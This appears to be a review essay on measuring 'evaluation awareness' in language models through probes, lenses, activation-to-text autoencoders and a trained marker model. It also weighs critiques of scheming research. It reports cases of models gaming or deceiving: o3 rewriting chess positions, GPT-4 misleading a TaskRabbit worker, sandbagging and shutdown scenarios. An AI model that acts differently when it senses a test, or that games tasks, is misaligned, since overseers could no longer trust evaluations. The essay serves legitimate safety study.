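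## Distinctions that language models act on but do not state

A language model, unlike a chess network, can be asked why it did something, but its answer may leave out what made the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites experiments in which a biased hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. It also describes a 2005 study in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and many people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The experimenters knew these explanations were wrong because they had a record of the original choice, but there is usually no such record for a language model.

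The distinction between being tested and being used matters especially because it affects how far researchers can trust their other results. A test predicts a model's behaviour in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model's recognition of tests is usually called *evaluation awareness*. In the working sense of a concept, this need only mean that the model sorts prompts into tests and ordinary requests and acts on the difference.

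Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The fall in mentions doesn't show that recognition had become rarer. The later questions don't show what the model had recognised at the time either, because a question can raise a possibility that played no part in the original answer.

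### Representation, mention and steering

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) separately measured whether open-weight models' activations differ between tests and ordinary use, whether the models mention a test, and whether changing the activations changes what the models mention.

They made a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activations of layer $\ell$ at the end of prompt $x$, the probe's direction is the average difference between the real-user prompt $x_i^+$ and the evaluator prompt $x_i^-$:

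$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a_\ell(x_i^+)-a_\ell(x_i^-)\big)$$

They then tested the probe on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. They measured the probability that the probe would rate a random WildChat request as more like ordinary use than a random MASK prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. In all six models, the best layer scored above 0.7, although some layers scored below 0.5.

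The control with random directions can't rule out a confounder, because MASK prompts also differ from WildChat requests in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reply that the 16 pairs match in these respects, so the probe is unlikely to detect those differences. That is a good answer for length and topic, but a real user is also human and an AI evaluator is not. A probe for that difference might also separate casual conversations from benchmark questions.

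To measure mentions, they collected 3,000 responses from each model to 1,000 MASK prompts. Another language model scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). For four of the models, they pushed the activations towards the evaluator side and recorded the largest rise in the average score.

| Model | Responses scoring above 0 | Largest rise from steering |
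|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | about 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | irregular, with many empty responses |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | about 0.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-49B | 0.2% | not tested |

Olmo3-32B, which mentioned tests most often, responded only weakly to steering, though the researchers didn't steer the same layers in every model. The probe also barely predicted which prompts would lead to a mention. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and random directions did about as well.

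This divergence is less striking than it sounds because every prompt in the comparison came from MASK, so the probe's ability to tell tests from ordinary use couldn't contribute to the correlation. Any correlation had to come from differences among test prompts, and few responses mentioned a test. Adding WildChat requests to the comparison would give the two measures a better chance to correlate.

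The probe and the response scores agree more closely on average than on individual prompts. Heidari and colleagues examined the Olmo models at several stages of training and found that the probe already worked somewhat before the models learned to act as assistants. It worked better after the first round of assistant training, when the share of the smaller model's responses that scored above 0 also rose, from 0.5% to 3.7%. Two measures can rise together over training and still disagree about individual prompts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what happened in a particular conversation.

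The steering results show that the direction can affect what a model writes about tests, but not that it affects how the model handles the task. A vector made from prompts about evaluators may only make the model more likely to write about evaluators. Heidari and colleagues didn't use MASK's own honesty scoring. Running it with and without steering would show whether the models' honesty also changed.

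Other studies have looked at behaviour, with mixed results. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one study changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing remarks about testing in their written reasoning. Another found that such edits had at most small effects on open models' answers. How much a model's behaviour depends on this distinction probably varies with the model and the task.

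### Which states a model can report

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is able to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

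$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ denotes the activations of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ denotes the last layer's activations at the same or a later position. Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and passing the result to the model's usual output stage gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues adapted for chess, skips the multiplication and so works less well in early layers.

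In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" had a high score. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers then split the activations for various concepts into two parts, one made from 16 of the lens's word directions and the other containing the remainder. The word directions accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping them put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5% of trials, and this effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the word directions in later layers.

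The result follows partly from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their average effect on words. A different experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations, added the direction for "lightning" while it read the message, and asked what it detected. The model didn't mention lightning in its reply until it reached that question. The added state was available for an answer without affecting everything the model wrote.

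A model can also act on a distinction without having it ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to predict the next word of a passage set in the past. Its prediction fit the tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model used the distinction both times, but the question affected whether the word for it became available. This is a good reason not to rely on asking a model afterwards whether it noticed a test.

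The basic lens can find only concepts whose names are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so the model may still be able to report a concept that the lens does not list. The paper also reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared during safety tests, and that removing the directions for those words could lead to harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. This is more direct evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the distinction than a change in how often it mentions tests. But a model might treat a scenario as fiction without representing that it is being tested.

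### Translating activations into sentences

A list of words leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained two copies of a language model to turn activations into prose and back again. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a set of activations $h$ in place of a word and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate close to the original, and the score is

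$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations. As with $r^2$ for the chess probes, 1 is perfect. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries written by another model, then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The descriptions still contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, for instance, one might name a king whom the text doesn't mention. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check them by other means.

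One check used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house", as intended.

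The researchers also used the method to check whether the model recognized tests without saying so. Descriptions referred to testing more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after they made the test prompts more realistic.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. In its example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the activations. If somebody replaced the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed activations, whether or not the claim was true.

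The paper makes a similar point about evaluation awareness. The comparisons with real conversations and with more realistic prompts show that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that responded to artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way, so the comparisons don't establish that the model believes somebody is testing it. Friedman and Duede raised the same problem about truth and expert opinion.

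The objection is correct about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept it, since they treat descriptions as hypotheses. The paper answers that the advice to check elsewhere fails where people most want the tool, because nobody can observe whether a released model represents its situation as a test. It proposes that researchers report what a description identifies separately from what it claims the state does, test those claims by intervention, and require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In the bad-news example, researchers could edit the claim about softening, steer the model with the resulting difference, and see whether its replies became blunter.

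### A model with a known answer

Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a neutral symbol, the section sign (§), in its reply whenever it recognised a test. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned tests, except on exam-style questions. The table shows the percentage of replies containing the symbol when the instructions did not mention testing, and when they described the interaction in three different ways.

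| Prompts | Nothing stated | A test | Deployment | Not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

The symbol is clearly related to tests, because one sentence in the instructions could nearly eliminate it. However, a model that has learned to add a symbol during tests may just be applying that rule to what the instructions say. The column without any statement is better evidence of what the model detects by itself, and there the model mostly adds the symbol to prompts that look like exams. It marked only 5% of the prompts from HarmBench, which is also a test.

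A comparison with the original Qwen model supports the same conclusion. Across 3,176 prompts, the symbol tended to appear where the original model's output included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42). It was slightly less common where the output included a remark that somebody seemed to be evaluating the model (−0.09). The known answer is therefore to a narrower question than whether the model recognised an evaluation.

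Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol to score methods that read activations. They built every method on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant, and applied each one before the symbol appeared. Besides probes and the Jacobian lens, they tried activation oracles, copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into them. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a random marked prompt above a random unmarked one, using activations from just before the model began reasoning. "Contrast probe" is the kind of probe Heidari and colleagues used. The other columns show the best version of each method.

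| Prompts | Contrast probe | Best probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No method worked on all four sets, although the researchers tried 10 probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle. The high scores on BBH are weak evidence that a method works, because a method could succeed there by detecting how the prompt starts. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with a score of 0.973.

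The symbol's narrow meaning may explain some of the failures, since a good detector of evaluations in general would give different results from a symbol that marks exam questions. It can't easily explain all of them, because some probes were trained specifically on remarks about test questions, and the best of these reached a median of only 0.64 at the start of the reasoning. The results come from one model, and a method might do better on a model that recognises tests differently.

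The contrast probe did no better than chance on three of the four sets, but its direction was the most effective for steering. Steering towards evaluation raised the share of marked HarmBench replies from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. These results are compatible because adding the direction may give the model information it can use, much as adding a sentence to the instructions would, even if the model doesn't normally represent exam-like prompts along that direction.

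### The comparison with ape language

Much of the interest in evaluation awareness comes from a larger worry about "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs in which he kept asking for an orange. An animal that signed almost at random until it got a treat would produce similar sequences.

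Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and deceived them about being a robot. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly and the models did, so the results couldn't distinguish strategic underperformance from following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves that might confuse the opponent as hacks, a definition that would also include ordinary bad moves. But o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that as hacking.

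One proposed control for some of the more dramatic scenarios, such as a model wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, is to give the model two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers as often over dessert as over shutdown, the wavering over shutdown is no special evidence of a wish to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing ambiguous acts in mental terms. One paper concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated, because the models could classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. Summerfield's group compares this to concluding that an image classifier knows whether its computer is indoors because it can tell pictures of rooms from pictures of fields. The objection also applies to the UK institute's later questions, but less strongly, since those were about the model's own interaction.

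Terrace had only Nim's behaviour as evidence, whereas AI researchers can also change a network's activations. The newer studies of evaluation awareness address some of the criticisms by using random directions as controls and scoring detectors against an observable label. But like Morgan's canon, a preference for mundane explanations mainly guards against over-attribution. An act explained as instruction-following can still be harmful, since a model might follow an instruction its users never meant to give.

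### Deciding before the attribution is settled

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that scheming could be catastrophic, so people should accept weaker evidence and take precautions early. They answer that how severe a danger would be shouldn't affect the assessment of whether it exists, and that research without credibility harms the whole field. They concede that models improve every few months, and that adding every possible control could delay a study until it no longer mattered. They therefore accept that some early reports may be worth publishing, but think the field has favoured speed too much.

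Both sides can be right, because how likely an attribution is to be true and what to do about it are separate questions. Suppose the probability is $p$, the harm if it is true is $L$, and a precaution that would prevent the harm costs $c$. The precaution is worth taking on average if

$$pL>c$$

If the harm is 50 times the cost, a probability above 2% is enough, though 2% is far too low to justify announcing that a model schemes. Summerfield and colleagues warn that the harm, $L$, must not influence the estimate of the probability, $p$, and the inequality is consistent with this. Better controls still matter because they can move $p$ across the threshold in either direction.

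Some decisions about a model can be made without establishing what it believes. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model referred so often to being tested. The evaluator only had to decide whether the model's behaviour in those tests was still a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.
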